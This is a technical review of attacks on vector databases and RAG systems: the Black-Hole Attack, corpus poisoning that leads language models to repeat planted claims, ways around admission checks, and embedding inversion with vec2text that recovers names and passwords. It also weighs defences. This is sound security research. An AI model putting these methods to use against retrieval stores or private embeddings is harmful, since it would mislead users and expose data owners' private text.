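When a model's embeddings crowd together, a vector in the middle is fairly close to all of them. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) exploit this in their Black-Hole Attack, described in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*

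Take $n$ query embeddings $q_1, \dots, q_n$ of length 1, and let $m$ be their mean. The average cosine between two queries is

$$\frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{i} \sum_{j} q_i \cdot q_j = m \cdot m = |m|^2$$

(The sum includes each query paired with itself, which makes almost no difference if $n$ is large.) Now place a vector $c = m/|m|$ of length 1 along the mean. Its average cosine with the queries is

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i} q_i \cdot \frac{m}{|m|} = \frac{m \cdot m}{|m|} = |m|$$

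The mean $m$ of the unit query vectors is shorter than 1 unless they are all identical, so $|m|$ is larger than $|m|^2$. If $|m| = 0.8$, pairs of queries have an average cosine of 0.64, but the central vector has an average cosine of 0.8 with the queries. No other direction has a higher average, because the average cosine of any unit vector $x$ with the queries is $x \cdot m$, which is largest when $x$ points along $m$.

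The centre's advantage is $|m| - |m|^2$, which is 0.16 in this example. Its maximum is 0.25, at $|m| = 0.5$. Li, Zhou and colleagues measured advantages close to this maximum, 0.23 to 0.24, for stored documents with the encoders BGE, Contriever and GTE.

A planted vector reaches the top $k$ only if fewer than $k$ genuine passages have a higher cosine with the query, so a high average cosine across queries isn't enough. Suppose passages are distributed like queries, and a query's cosines with them follow a bell curve with mean 0.64 and standard deviation 0.05. A central vector whose cosine with the query is 0.80 is then 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. About seven passages in a collection of 10,000 would score higher, so the vector would make the top ten, but in a collection of a million, nearly 700 would.

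Li, Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern on real embeddings. The centre of a small collection was the nearest neighbour of many vectors, but the effect faded as the collection grew. They therefore divided the collection into more than 3,000 clusters and planted vectors at the centre of each. Vectors within a cluster are closer together than those in the whole collection, so the cluster's centre scores higher against them. If the average cosine between vectors in a cluster were 0.81, their average cosine with the centre would be 0.90. To rank first, the centre would mainly need to score higher than the cluster's own members.

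The planted vectors made up 1% of each collection, and the system ranked by cosine:

| Collection | Encoder | Queries with a planted vector in the top ten | Share of top-ten places taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Contriever | 93% | 77% |
| HotpotQA | BGE | 94% | 73% |
| Natural Questions | Contriever | 73% | 53% |
| Natural Questions | BGE | 80% | 58% |
| MS MARCO | Contriever | 72% | 55% |
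| MS MARCO | BGE | 46% | 30% |

The paper calls the number of planted vectors small, but 1% of Natural Questions is about 27,000 vectors, more than 50 times the 500 passages that Zhong and colleagues used, so these rates aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

The attacker doesn't need the stored vectors. In a second version, Li, Zhou and colleagues collected queries from other public datasets, encoded them with the same model, clustered them and planted vectors at the cluster centres. The planted vectors took more than 30% of the top-ten places on 10 of 14 collections. On Natural Questions they took 81%, compared with 53% for the version based on the stored passages. This may be because the best direction, according to the derivation, is the mean of the queries, and queries often lie in a somewhat different region from passages. The attack did poorly on the four collections where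 queries and passages were most alike.

The attack's serious limitation is that it inserts vectors directly. Someone who can only submit text would have to find a text whose embedding lies near the centre, where hardly any genuine documents lie. Li and colleagues' 2025 attack, which works without queries, is close to a text version because it aims at the average of a group of passages. It succeeded with Contriever, partly because of vector length, but mostly failed with several other retrievers.

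Direct insertion is realistic when an operator downloads a dataset together with ready-made embeddings. On three public datasets of this kind, planted vectors reached the top ten for at least 93% of queries. An operator could defend against this by encoding the texts again instead of using the supplied vectors. Li, Zhou and colleagues think this takes too many resources to do often, but checking a random sample would take far fewer. If 1% of the vectors don't match their texts, a sample of 500 will include at least one mismatch more than 99% of the time.

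### Filters and their limits

Zhong and colleagues showed that perplexity under GPT-2, an old and small language model, separates their gibberish from Wikipedia passages almost perfectly. This defence fails when the planted text is fluent. Pathak and Sharma tested a perplexity filter set to reject 1% of genuine documents. It caught all the HotFlip texts, which had a median perplexity of about 32,000, but none of the texts that repeated the query's wording in ordinary sentences and added a false claim. Those texts had a median perplexity of 33, slightly lower than the 41 of genuine documents.

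These fluent texts are easy to write because each is aimed at a known query. A fluent text that ranks high for thousands of unrelated queries would be much harder to write, so perplexity filters may still help against broad attacks.

**Checks on admission.** A store can also check each new document's embedding before accepting it. Pathak and Sharma proposed a check in earlier work that counts how many sample queries would have the new document in their top $k$, and rejects the document if the count is unusually high. This should catch a passage that ranks high for every query, but it can miss one aimed at a single query. For 51% of target queries, even a vector identical to the query passed the check.

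An attacker who wants to control all the results for one query can then add several such documents. In Pathak and Sharma's tests, ten vectors close to the target took all ten top places, and the check accepted nearly all of them. When they added two checks for suspicious groups of new documents, an attacker who spread the vectors more widely still took 4.5 of the ten places on average.

Pathak and Sharma argue that no check of this kind can succeed, because a coordinated attack looks the same as someone uploading several documents on a niche subject. Their proof shows that for any check based on the embeddings of new documents and a list of sample queries,

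$$\text{share of attacks caught} - \text{share of legitimate uploads rejected} \leq \text{TV}$$

TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of attacks and legitimate uploads, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. The inequality holds for any two distributions, so the conclusion depends only on how similar these two are.

To measure that, the researchers trained a classifier on every signal such a check could use. It caught only 4.2% of attacks when set to reject 1% of legitimate uploads. The legitimate uploads in that test were groups of real documents that the researchers had moved to the same thinly covered regions that the attack uses. When the real documents were left in their natural positions, the classifier separated attacks from them perfectly, even when the documents covered niche subjects. The limit therefore applies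 to stores that often receive uploads in thinly covered regions. It is not known how common those stores are, and the paper's claim that checks on admission are a dead end goes further than this evidence.

Pathak and Sharma had more success with a check at retrieval time. It flags a query when its top results are all recent documents that hardly any other query retrieves. In a test, it caught all 300 attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. They acknowledge that an attacker could evade it by adding the documents slowly, targeting popular questions or sending fake queries, but they did not test it against these tactics.

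**Limits on hubs.** A hub is a vector that appears among the nearest neighbours of unusually many others, as a central vector does. One remedy is to subtract the mean from every embedding and scale the results back to length 1. After the subtraction $|m|$ is 0, so the collection has no central direction to exploit. Li, Zhou and colleagues found that this reduced the planted vectors' share of the top ten to 2–12%, but it also reduced recall to 59–77%. A gentler method kept recall at 86% or more but left the attack largely intact.

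They also tried removing the hubs. Their detector uses a sample of stored vectors as test queries and deletes any vector that comes up more than twice as often as the median. The share of top-ten places that planted vectors took was:

| Collection | Centres of stored passages, before | After | Centres of public queries, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 77% | 7% | 93% | 92% |
| MS MARCO | 55% | 2% | 39% | 17% |
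| Natural Questions | 53% | 2% | 81% | 68% |

Recall stayed above 94%. The detector fails in the right half of the table because its test queries are passages, while the planted vectors lie where queries tend to be. An operator with a log of real queries could test with those instead, which seems likely to work better, but Li, Zhou and colleagues did not try it.

Li and Lupart tested adversarial training by fine-tuning SimLM on 7,000 query-document pairs, each with one of their planted texts as a hard negative. The attack's success rate fell by an average of only 7.9% in relative terms, for example from 50% to 46%. Ordinary search results did not get worse, unlike in some of the experiments with near-copies. They call the experiment preliminary, and more training data might reduce the attack's success rate further.

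Most of these figures come from attacks that were not adapted to the defence. *ProGRank* (2026), which proposes a defence of its own, notes that adaptive poisoning has made many earlier defences less effective in benchmark tests. A defence can also lower attack success by damaging ordinary search, so *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) measures both how much attack success falls and how much retrieval success falls when there is no attack.

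### From a retrieved passage to a changed answer

In a RAG system, reaching the top $k$ is only the first step. If an attack can change an answer only through retrieved text, its overall success rate is

$$P(\text{answer changed}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{answer changed} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

Zhong and colleagues measured only the first factor. Their gibberish passages could push useful ones out of the results but contained no claim for a language model to repeat. When they required each passage to begin with a fixed conspiracy claim, ten passages reached the top 20 for 59.6% of questions with Contriever, down from 98.1% without the claim.

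*PoisonedRAG* (2024) measures how often planted texts make a system's final answer to a chosen question the wrong one the attacker wanted. With five planted texts per question among 2.7 million genuine ones, the attack succeeded for 97% of the target questions from Natural Questions. Neither paraphrasing nor perplexity filtering was a sufficient defence. The result is alarming for anyone who relies on the answer to a question that an attacker can predict, but the attacker needs five more texts for each further question.

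How many questions a planted text affects depends on how it states the false claim. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes two versions of such an attack. In the simpler version, the text is written for one question, and the system still answers correctly when asked a related question that isn't a paraphrase of it. In the second, a language model writes the false claim as general knowledge to try to affect related questions too.

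In Pathak and Sharma's test, ten fluent planted documents took all ten places in the results for the target query, and the language model Qwen2.5-7B then repeated the planted claim for 88% of the targets. It never did so without the attack. The claim was a meaningless code presented as the correct answer, which made it easy to recognise in the output. But the test gives little evidence of how the model would treat a false claim that contradicts what it learned in training. The results also contained no genuine passages to contradict the claim. Some defences have the model answer from each passage separately and then combine the answers, which works only if most of the passages are genuine.

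The Black-Hole Attack does more damage to retrieval than to answers. Li, Zhou and colleagues added it to LongRAG, a question-answering system, and measured F1, which scores the overlap between the system's answer and the correct one. F1 fell from 51.8 to 37.0 on HotpotQA, from 44.5 to 33.3 on 2WikiMQA and from 23.2 to 7.5 on MuSiQue. Even after a second model reranked the results, they still included planted vectors for more than 80% of the queries, but F1 on HotpotQA and 2WikiMQA fell by only 25 to 29%. The answering model may have used the remaining genuine passages or its own knowledge. F1 also doesn't distinguish answers that repeated the attacker's content from other wrong answers.

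In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), planted fluent texts made up 0.069% of a collection of five million and reached the top ten for 79.3% of queries. An attack can fail at retrieval or at the answering stage. An analysis of failed attacks attributes 43.5% to a rewording of the query that changed what the retriever returned, 31.0% to the language model hedging when the question was paraphrased, and 24.5% to other passages outweighing the planted one. Simple filters alone did not stop the attack, and combining defences at both stages gave the best protection.

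All these results come from experiments on copies of public datasets. There seems to be no publicly documented case of anyone using these methods against a deployed search engine or chatbot. In their 2025 reproduction, Li and colleagues call corpus poisoning fairly common in practice and mention malicious product descriptions in online shops, but they name no incident. The lack of reports is only mildly reassuring, because an operator could easily mistake a fluent planted passage for an ordinary inaccurate page.

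## Reconstructing a text from its embedding

Embedding inversion means reconstructing all or part of a text from its embedding. The attacker needs only a copy of the stored embeddings, whereas poisoning a collection requires adding something to it. Inversion puts at risk any organisation that shares or keeps only the embeddings because it believes nobody can read anything from a list of numbers.

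Most inversion attacks assume that the attacker has obtained some embeddings, for instance through a data breach or from an employee of the database company, and can query the encoder that produced them. Querying is easy if the encoder is a public model or a commercial service. Some attacks work without querying that encoder, including one described in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of attacks and defences.

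### How vec2text works

The best-known method is vec2text, which Morris and colleagues introduced in 2023. It uses two language models, the decoder described earlier and a second one that corrects the decoder's guesses. Given a stolen embedding $e$, it works as follows:

1. The first model takes $e$ alone and writes a first guess at the text.
2. The attacker sends the guess to the encoder and receives its embedding, $\hat{e}$.
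3. The second model, called the corrector, takes $e$, $\hat{e}$, the difference $e - \hat{e}$ and the words of the guess, and writes a new version.
4. The attacker embeds the new version and repeats the correction for as long as the cosine with $e$ keeps rising.

The difference $e - \hat{e}$ makes the corrector effective. If the guess has the wrong year, for example, the difference should point roughly along whatever direction the encoder uses for years. The corrector has learned from millions of examples which changes of wording correspond to which differences. Because it is a language model that takes a sequence of tokens as input, a small network first turns each of the three vectors into 16 token-like vectors.

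The search can also keep several candidates at once. If it keeps eight, the corrector writes eight new versions of each, and the eight versions whose embeddings are closest to $e$ go on to the next round.

Morris and colleagues tested how much the re-embedding contributes by training a corrector without it. After 50 rounds, this corrector recovered 4.2% of the texts exactly, compared with 52.0% for the normal one. The first guess matters much less. The method recovered 50.0% of the texts after 20 rounds when it started from random tokens, and 51.6% when it started from the first model's guess.

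A small organisation could do the preparation. Training took about two days on four graphics cards, and embedding five million training texts of 70 tokens each cost about $35 at OpenAI's 2023 prices.

### What the 92% refers to

In the most quoted result, vec2text recovered 92% of texts exactly. The texts were Wikipedia passages cut to 32 tokens, the same kind of text as in the training data. The encoder was GTR-base, an open model for search, and the attack used 50 rounds with several candidates. The experiment's other results were much lower. Each cell below gives the share of texts recovered exactly, followed by the average cosine similarity between the reconstruction's embedding and the stolen one. Ada-002 is an older OpenAI encoder.

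| Stage | GTR-base, 32 tokens | Ada-002, about 32 tokens | Ada-002, about 81 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| First guess | 0%, 0.91 | 0%, 0.94 | 0.6%, 0.95 |
| 1 round | 0%, 0.96 | 5.2%, 0.96 | 1.4%, 0.97 |
| 50 rounds | 40.6%, 0.99 | 14.8%, 0.98 | 3.4%, 0.99 |
| 50 rounds, several candidates | 92.0%, 0.99 | 60.9%, 0.99 | 8.0%, 0.99 |

After one round, the average cosine similarity is already 0.96 or 0.97, but exact recovery is between 0% and 5.2%. At an average of 0.99, exact recovery ranges from 3.4% to 92.0%, so cosine similarity rounded to two decimals is a poor indicator of whether the wording is right.

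Exact recovery is a strict standard, because one wrong token makes the whole text count as a failure. If each of 32 tokens were right 97% of the time, independently of the others, the whole text would be right only 38% of the time. For the longer texts in the last column, 8.0% exact recovery goes with a token F1 of 84, which means that most of the tokens were correct. (Token F1 measures how many tokens two texts share, regardless of order, and runs from 0 to 100 here.)

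Two later studies confirm the main result. Seputis and Langerak (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, reran the released attack models and recovered 94.0% of the 32-token Wikipedia passages and 8.1% of the longer texts. They also found that the attack depends heavily on text length. The model trained on texts of up to 128 tokens recovered only 4.8% of the 32-token texts embedded with ada-002. The original paper had reported 60.9% using an unreleased model trained for that length. An attacker who doesn't know how long the stolen texts are may need several models.

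In *Understanding and Mitigating the Threat of Vec2Text to Dense Retrieval Systems*, Zhuang, Koopman and colleagues (2024) found that Morris and colleagues had mistakenly left out GTR-base's last layer in the original experiment, so they were inverting vectors the encoder does not normally produce. The error hardly matters for privacy. With four candidates per round, the original attack model recovered 75.8% of the passages, and a new one trained on the correct embeddings for half as long recovered 75.2%. Both figures are below 92%, probably because the search was narrower.

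Recovery is less reliable on text unlike the attack's training data. Across about 15 other collections, the original attack did best on short questions from Quora, recovering 66% of them exactly. On news articles of 128 tokens, its BLEU score was only 14.5. BLEU measures shared sequences of words and is 100 for an identical text. Even so, the average cosine was at least 0.95 on every collection. Seputis and Langerak got lower BLEU scores on several of these collections, such as 8.6 instead of 22.8 on biomedical abstracts.

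### A cosine of 0.99 with the wrong date

An example from Morris and colleagues shows that a reconstructed text can have a high cosine similarity to the original and still differ from it. The original sentence is about Nabo Gass, a German glass artist born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen.

| Round | Reconstructed birth details | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 August 1974, Erlangen | 0.85 |
| 2 | 18 August 1954, Egeland | 0.99 |
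| 3 | 25 August 1954, Ebingen (one comma missing) | 0.99 |
| 4 | 25 August 1954, Ebingen (identical text) | 1.00 |

The second and third versions have the same score to two decimal places, although one gives the wrong date and town. An attacker who stopped at a score of 0.99 could not tell whether the names, numbers or word order were correct.

Cosine similarity guides the search well, even though it handles near-copies badly elsewhere. In FOF-Bench, a near-copy needs to outscore a long rewrite that scores low, whereas in an inversion attack it would have to outscore the original text, which scores the maximum of 1 because its embedding is the target. The search therefore only has to detect which version is slightly closer to the target, and differences in the third or fourth decimal are enough.

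A cosine similarity of exactly 1 is also strong evidence that the attacker has found the right text. Different texts can in principle share an embedding, but Morris and colleagues found no sign that such collisions cause problems, and very few of their reconstructions had a high cosine similarity but a low BLEU score. This suggests that unrelated texts rarely have a high cosine similarity to the original, but it is weaker evidence about near-copies, because a single wrong date barely lowers BLEU.

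### Names, emails and passwords

An inexact reconstruction can still violate privacy if it reveals a name or a diagnosis. Morris and colleagues tested Vec2text on hospital notes from the MIMIC-III database, with invented names in place of those removed for privacy. They cut the notes to 32 tokens and kept only those that contained a name. Vec2text recovered 26.0% of the notes exactly and the full name in 89.2% of them. Its first guess alone contained the full name in only 10.8%.

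Exact recovery therefore greatly understates the loss of privacy in this case. One failed reconstruction changed the surname "Arntson" to "Arpson" but got the first name right, along with the fact that an infant was still on a breathing tube. The attack was best at recovering general clinical words such as "transferred" and worst at detailed descriptions, including specific terms such as "hypoxic" and the times of procedures.

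Passwords are harder to recover because they often have no meaning for the encoder to record. Seputis and Langerak embedded 3,000 passwords from a 2015 leak and attacked the embeddings with the released models. They recovered 36% of the easy passwords, 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones from ada-002 embeddings, but none from GTR-base embeddings. Each password was embedded on its own, so the test doesn't show how often an attacker could extract one from the embedding of a longer document.

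### Inversion without training for each encoder

Vec2text needs a new pair of models for every encoder. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) presents ZSinvert, a method that avoids this. An ordinary language model extends 30 partial texts one token at a time. At each step it generates 30 likely continuations of each text, and the program keeps the 30 results whose embeddings have the highest cosine with the stolen embedding. The program then prompts the language model for sentences similar to the best result and repeats the search.

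A separate correction model predicts the original text from the candidates. It doesn't use the stolen embedding, so it can be trained once and work with any encoder. The researchers trained it in ten minutes on reconstructions of 400 documents embedded with Contriever, and it also improved the results for three other encoders. Inverting one embedding takes about 90 seconds on a single graphics card.

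The abstract-level summary of the results is a token F1 above 50 and a cosine above 0.90, but these two figures rarely describe the same text:

| Encoder | F1 before correction | Cosine before | F1 after correction | Cosine after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR | 31.8 | 0.94 | 54.4 | 0.87 |
| GTE-Qwen | 23.0 | 0.90 | 50.4 | 0.81 |
| Contriever | 59.0 | 0.90 | 59.5 | 0.81 |
| GTE | 38.1 | 0.97 | 52.9 | 0.94 |

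Only GTE meets both standards after correction. For every encoder, correction makes the wording more accurate but lowers the cosine. The search can raise the cosine by using odd word combinations that aren't in the original, and the correction model turns these into a plausible sentence whose embedding is farther from the original's. So when candidates come from different methods, the one with the higher cosine isn't necessarily the better reconstruction.

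Zhang and colleagues also tested their attack on emails from Enron, a US energy company. GPT-4 judged that between 82% and 92% of the reconstructions, depending on the encoder, leaked information about the original. The test was only whether a reconstruction revealed any information at all, so a correct topic could be enough. Some reconstructions were more specific, including a garbled one that still mentioned a picture making money, printing and St Lucie, the county in the original email's subject line.

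### Newer commercial encoders

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained vec2text for two commercial encoders, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, and retrained it for GTR-base. They tested 800 texts of each of five types, all between 60 and 80 characters long. The table gives the share recovered exactly, ignoring capital letters and surrounding spaces:

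| Type of text | GTR-base | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8% | 47.4% | 31.6% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 24.5% | 18.5% |
| Paraphrases of the general instructions | 8.1% | 19.8% | 12.6% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 14.4% | 9.9% |
| Short pieces of computer code | 6.0% | 9.8% | 7.0% |

Elaasar and Lopes caution against comparing these rates with the original 92%, because the texts and search settings differ. They allowed at most five rounds and kept only one candidate. Their models had also trained on passages of up to 128 tokens, much longer than the test texts, and the earlier reproduction suggests that such a mismatch can lower recovery considerably. The figures are better read as what an attack achieves with fairly little computation than as evidence that newer encoders are safer.

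The high rate for health-related instructions may not hold for medical text such as patient records. The instructions are questions that people typed to a chatbot, and many follow a pattern such as "What are the symptoms of", which a language model can easily guess. The comparison between encoders uses a single training run for each, so another run might change their order.

The study did not measure how often the attack recovered names, numbers or other sensitive items. Its examples suggest that the rate of exact recovery again understates how much information leaks. In one example, the attack reconstructed a sentence about a novel's publication with the correct year, city and publisher, but moved the city to the end. This counts as a failure because the wording doesn't match exactly.

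### Why noise spoils the wording first

The simplest defence is to add random noise to each embedding before storing it. Morris and colleagues added Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\lambda$ to every coordinate of GTR-base's embeddings. They measured retrieval by nDCG@10 and reconstruction by BLEU after ten rounds:

| $\lambda$ | Retrieval | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.302 | 80.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.302 | 72.3 |
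| 0.01 | 0.296 | 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

Adding noise at a level of 0.01 lowers retrieval quality by about 2% and prevents most of the reconstruction. At a level of 0.1, search no longer works. Seputis and Langerak found the same pattern on five collections, and note that the operator has to set the noise level carefully.

Random noise at $\lambda = 0.01$ mostly preserves the ranking of passages because it barely moves an embedding along any one direction. If the embeddings have length 1, a passage's score for a given query changes by about $\lambda$. The difference between two passages' scores then changes by about $\lambda\sqrt{2}$, or 0.014. Two passages whose scores differ by 0.05 usually stay in the same order, since that gap is more than three times the typical change. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the typical change is 0.14, which is larger than most differences between passages' scores.

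The corrector, by contrast, uses the whole difference vector. With GTR-base's 768 coordinates, noise at $\lambda = 0.01$ has a length of about $0.01 \times \sqrt{768} = 0.28$. That is about the distance to a text with a cosine of 0.96, roughly the level vec2text reaches after one round. Even if the guess is perfect, the corrector still receives a difference of that size, which in training meant that some words were wrong. The right text also no longer scores 1, so the attacker can't use that score to tell that the search is complete.

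This doesn't mean that the noise has erased the details. Suppose that an attacker has both the original text and a near-copy whose embedding has a cosine of 0.99 with the original's. Without noise, the original leads by 0.01. If $e'$ is the near-copy's embedding and $n$ the noise, the lead becomes

$$(e + n) \cdot (e - e') = 0.01 + n \cdot (e - e')$$

The last term has a standard deviation of $\lambda \lVert e - e' \rVert$, or 0.0014, so the lead is about seven standard deviations. An attacker who compared the two texts directly would almost always pick the right one. For a near-copy with a cosine similarity of 0.999, the lead is about two standard deviations, so the attacker would sometimes lose the smallest details. The attacker could in principle still recover most of the facts in the near-copies discussed earlier, if they could find the right candidates.

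ZSinvert fits this explanation, because it only compares scores and never uses the difference vector. When Zhang and colleagues raised the noise from 0.001 to 0.01, its F1 for GTR barely changed, going from 52.3 to 53.8. They conclude that noise is not an effective defence as long as retrieval still works. That is convincing for the gist of a text, but ZSinvert rarely recovers exact wording even without noise, so the test can't show whether noise protects the wording. At $\lambda = 0.1$, where GTR's embeddings are useless for search, F1 was still 32, so part of any F1 score probably comes from common words.

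An attacker can also train vec2text on noisy embeddings. Zhuang and colleagues did this for the retriever DPR with $\lambda = 0.1$. DPR tolerates more noise than GTR-base, possibly because it compares embeddings by dot product and its vectors are longer. The noise lowered BLEU from 70.7 to 10.0, and retraining raised it to 17.4. Retraining also raised exact recovery from 0% to 0.5% and token F1 from 42 to 50. The retrained attack regains little of the exact wording, but its output shares about half its tokens with the original. Nobody checked whether those tokens included names. The retrained attack also did much worse on clean embeddings than the ordinary attack, which may mean it needed more training.

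### Other changes to the stored vectors

Researchers have tested several alternatives to adding noise. The retrieval column gives the share of questions with a correct passage in the top 20. For 8-bit rounding, it instead gives nDCG@10 on a collection of arguments.

| Defence | Tested by | Retrieval, before and after | BLEU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 coordinates instead of 768 | Zhuang and colleagues | 80.0%, 78.4% | 70.7, 25.1 |
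| Product quantisation | Zhuang and colleagues | 80.0%, 80.1% | 70.7, 1.9 |
| Multiplying by a secret number | Zhuang and colleagues | 80.0%, 80.0% | 70.7, 1.2 |
| 8-bit rounding | Seputis and Langerak | 0.281, 0.281 | 59.1, 19.0 |

Reducing the number of coordinates leaves less room for detail, and it cut exact recovery from 31.9% to 3.5% even though the researchers retrained vec2text for the shorter vectors. Recovery also depends on the encoder. In two versions of DPR that differed only in pooling, the attack recovered 34.5% of texts with first-token pooling and 48.0% with mean pooling, although both versions retrieved equally well. Zhuang and colleagues therefore advise against mean pooling where privacy is a concern.

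**Quantisation** means storing each number with less precision, mainly to save space. The results look suspiciously good. Product quantisation splits a vector into pieces and stores, for each piece, the index of the closest entry in a table. In the version above, every piece is a single coordinate with 256 possible values, so the stored codes still describe the vector closely and retrieval doesn't suffer. A near-zero BLEU is hard to explain unless the attack received the codes instead of the vectors they stand for. The search engine needs the table to compute scores, so a thief who copied both the table and the codes could rebuild the vectors.

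The 8-bit result raises a similar doubt. For a vector of length 1 with 768 coordinates of typical size, rounding to 8 bits shifts each coordinate by roughly 0.0003. Rounding lowered BLEU by 40 points, while random noise of 0.001, a larger change, lowered it by only eight. A few unusually large coordinates would make the rounding coarser, but probably not by enough to explain the whole drop. Seputis and Langerak warn that an attacker who knows about the rounding could train on rounded vectors and recover some of the lost detail.

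**Secret transformations.** Zhuang and colleagues proposed that each user apply a secret linear transformation to all their embeddings, and tested multiplication by -2.6. Every dot product between a query and a passage is multiplied by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change, but vec2text fails because it wasn't trained on such vectors. However, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases*, point out that an attacker can undo a secret scaling by rescaling every vector back to length 1. If the factor is negative, the attacker would need one more attempt, with the signs flipped.

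A secret rotation would be better, because it also preserves every cosine and rescaling doesn't undo it. But an attacker who knew roughly 768 of the stored texts could embed them, match them to the stored vectors and solve for the rotation.

**Encryption.** Ordinary encryption protects a stolen disk, but the server has to decrypt the vectors to search them. Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers, but it takes much more computing time. Cao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *OSNIP*, propose a method for prompts sent to a language model that needs less computation. A network on the user's computer uses a secret key to move the prompt's embedding almost to a right angle with the original, while hardly changing the model's output. They call this encryption, although its protection comes from training, not a cryptographic proof. They tested it on 12 sets of language tasks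 but not on search, so they did not measure how much privacy it would give a retriever or how much it would reduce search quality. A cosine near 0 with the original would be a serious obstacle to search.

**Storing embeddings of questions.** Feng and colleagues store embeddings of questions that the document could answer, instead of the document's own embedding. A language model writes several questions for each document, and a separate list records which document each question belongs to. With this defence, vec2text's output had an average word overlap with the document of 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.34 when the attacker knew the defence and its settings. Feng and colleagues report that retrieval worked about as well as in an undefended system.

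Low overlap between the reconstructed text and the document is weak evidence of privacy here, because the attacker may have reconstructed one of the questions perfectly. A question that names a patient and an illness would reveal the most sensitive fact in a long medical record while sharing few words with it.

### Writing planted passages with vec2text

Attackers can also use inversion to write passages for corpus poisoning. Zhuang and colleagues targeted the average embedding of each cluster of training queries, as earlier attacks did, but generated the passages with vec2text instead of HotFlip. This requires only the encoder's outputs, not its parameters. Once trained, vec2text generates a passage in about five seconds, compared with about two hours for HotFlip on the same hardware.

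They tested the passages on Natural Questions with GTR-base. For comparison, they also inserted the average vectors directly, as if a text with exactly that embedding existed. The table gives the share of new questions with a planted item in the top 20:

| Planted items | HotFlip | Vec2text | Average vectors inserted directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5% | 1.2% | 30.4% |
| 100 | too slow to test | 9.1% | 62.0% |
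| 1,000 | too slow to test | 33.5% | 87.3% |

The large gap between the last two columns probably reflects a lack of texts with embeddings near the centre of a cluster, which also limits the Black-Hole Attack. One Vec2text passage, which reads like a muddled question about when a television season comes out, has a cosine similarity of only 0.85 with the average embedding it was meant to match. A gibberish passage from HotFlip reached 0.96. Vec2text may have done worse here because it learned to write natural text.

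The secret transformation that the same researchers proposed against reconstruction would not stop this attack. The operator's software encodes and transforms the text the attacker submits like any other document. Since the transformation preserves every ranking, the planted passage ranks as high as it would if the embeddings were not transformed.
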